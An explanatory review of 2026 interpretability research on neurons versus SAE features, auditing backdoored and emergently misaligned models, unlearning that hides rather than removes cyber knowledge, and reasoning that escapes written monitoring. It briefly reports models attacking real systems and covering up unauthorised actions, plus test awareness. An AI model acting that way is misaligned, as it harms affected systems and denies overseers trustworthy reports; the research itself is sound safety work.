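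Cammarata thinks the reason meanings share a neuron matters more than how many there are. If a neuron's other meanings grew out of its main one, a researcher has some idea where to look for more, whereas in an arbitrary mixture, knowing one meaning doesn't help find the rest. Related meanings are therefore an advantage for someone trying to understand the neuron, but less of one for someone who wants to use it as an alarm.

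Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a representation of socks. The same objection applies to SAE features, which can also jointly represent something that none of them represents alone.

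Even if most neurons have one meaning, superposition would remain in the residual stream. In a deep model, many more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. If most of those neurons have distinct meanings, the stream must carry more concepts than it has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be perpendicular. SAEs trained on the residual stream, such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, would still have a purpose.

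### Testing descriptions of neurons

Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token.

When the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. This partly addresses a concern from the one-layer experiment, where Bricken and colleagues rated weak activations too because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning on their strongest examples. If weak activations have little effect, the case for ignoring them is stronger. But a small rise in loss can come with a larger drop in ability, as it did with OpenAI's SAE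 for GPT-4.

Besides comparing the texts that activate a neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate it and how later neurons use its output. They grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Comparing circuits is a better standard than relying on a person's sense of what is related, although researchers still have to decide how different two circuits must be to count as separate modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

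AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers removed a neuron's activity and replaced it with activations predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
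- From the descriptions, AI agents wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The tests show that the descriptions capture much of what makes a neuron strongly active. They don't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a description can list several. Comparison with random text is also an easy test, since a description of a neuron for Colorado could pass it without distinguishing Colorado from Utah.

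All the results on removing weak activations had come from one model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep on every token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore proportionally sparser, but explaining a single token requires reading more neurons.

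Goodfire's own model also had many neurons to read, with 320 remaining in each layer. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token across the whole model, although it reproduced the MLP outputs only approximately. Neurons have no such error because they are the model's own parts. Unlike SAE features, they also don't depend on a dictionary's size or random starting weights. However, a graph made of neurons would probably be much larger.

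### What a neuron writes

On 23 November, a participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme and a colleague at the company published their own study of neurons in open models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) addresses three reasons why researchers had given up on neurons: a neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

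The researchers looked at a neuron's output as well as what activates it, using the J-lens to turn the output vector into words. One neuron in layer 28 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is called John. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

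In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This measures what a neuron writes, whereas Cammarata measured how many kinds of text activate it. The result also depends on the J-lens, which reads only what a model can express in words and so could miss a second meaning that has no word. Someone who shares Nanda's view might also object that a program and an evangelist have only a name in common.

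Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether an output vector has the same meaning throughout the model. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes it easier to compare neurons in different layers, which had seemed to require methods such as crosscoders.

The third objection remains partly true. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still use them to see how the model recalls it. Finding the neurons for a fact may therefore be easier than removing the fact.

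### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

A neuron adds a fixed output vector when a particular context occurs, so it is both a detector and something like a steering vector built into the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons could replace trained tools. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens words. This method requires no labelled examples of the target concept and no new dictionary.

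The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *AxBench* also found that a linear probe trained on examples was a much better detector than SAE features chosen by their labels. Because the two studies used different data, their results can't show whether neurons are better detectors than SAE features. Both suggest that labelled examples are useful whether researchers work with neurons or SAE features.

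For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods and needed no extra training. But in *AxBench*, prompting had scored more than three times as high as difference-of-means vectors or SAE features, so a neuron that only matches those methods would be a poor substitute for a prompt when prompting is an option.

The researchers also used neurons to audit finetuned models. They identified neurons behind the new behaviour by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They tested this on models with planted backdoors and on models showing two less direct effects of finetuning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to the trait.

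The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which would explain why existing descriptions of neurons remain useful afterwards. As in most audits, researchers had planted the behaviours. The comparison also requires the weights of both versions of the model, which a developer has but an outside auditor of a commercial model usually doesn't.

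### Knowledge that unlearning left in place

Unlearning methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities. Shone and Dunlap studied 23 publicly available models in which these methods had been used to target cybersecurity knowledge. The models seemed to have lost that knowledge when given the standard test, WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy fell towards chance, while their general performance held up.

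A second measure, based on the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer, gave a different result. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

Neurons helped to explain why. With the methods that did best on the standard test, some neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text. Their activity adds noise that disrupts the answer without removing the knowledge, so the mechanism resembles a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. With several other methods, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it in layers near the end, which also damages its performance on unrelated text.

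This result is more useful for safety than another score for detection or steering, because it shows that models can pass a standard test and still have the knowledge. The study didn't test whether the 14 models could help anyone carry out an attack. The researchers suspect that actually erasing the knowledge might look worse on current tests, because that knowledge is connected to harmless subjects. They suggest keeping dangerous information separate from the start of training instead.

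### Anthropic turns to present-day safety

While Cammarata was arguing that researchers might soon understand whole networks, Anthropic was putting less emphasis on that goal. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, however, the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

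The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research at several levels of abstraction on how models think and how they generalise from training.

One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI reported a similar trend, with GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

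The finding about Mythos 5.2 concerns what the model can do and isn't evidence that it hides its reasoning in ordinary use. But monitoring a model's text offers more protection when the model has to write down the steps of a difficult plan, so that protection weakens as the model needs to write less, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

Existing tools can reveal some unwritten steps. Attribution graphs showed Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, and the J-lens showed "spider" before an answer about the number of legs. But these were short chains on simple prompts, and a monitor would have to follow much longer ones in real work. Lindsey therefore calls for improving and evaluating methods that inspect activations, as well as using them.

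The other main reason is the growing need to investigate misconduct. Claude and other models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and the team had put considerable effort into investigating the cyber incidents. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in the context led to its decision. Interpretability should be able to help with both, but it still has far to go. In the Mythos 5 investigation, the activations supported only a weak conclusion.

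The change affects SAEs and circuit tracing because they were the main methods of the older programme. SAEs supplied the parts, and attribution graphs described how they interact. With full decomposition no longer the main aim, there is one less reason to build ever larger dictionaries, but the methods can still help with narrower questions. SAE features had helped the team study Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and an attribution graph had supported the explanation of how Opus 4.6 handled a faulty calculation tool.

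Cammarata would probably consider the narrower questions harder. In passages that thezvi quotes, he argues that each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could mean, so understanding a whole network may be easier than isolating a vague concept such as deception. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea highly speculative. Meanwhile, Anthropic's team has investigations to complete, and it can use partial explanations if they correctly predict what a model will do.
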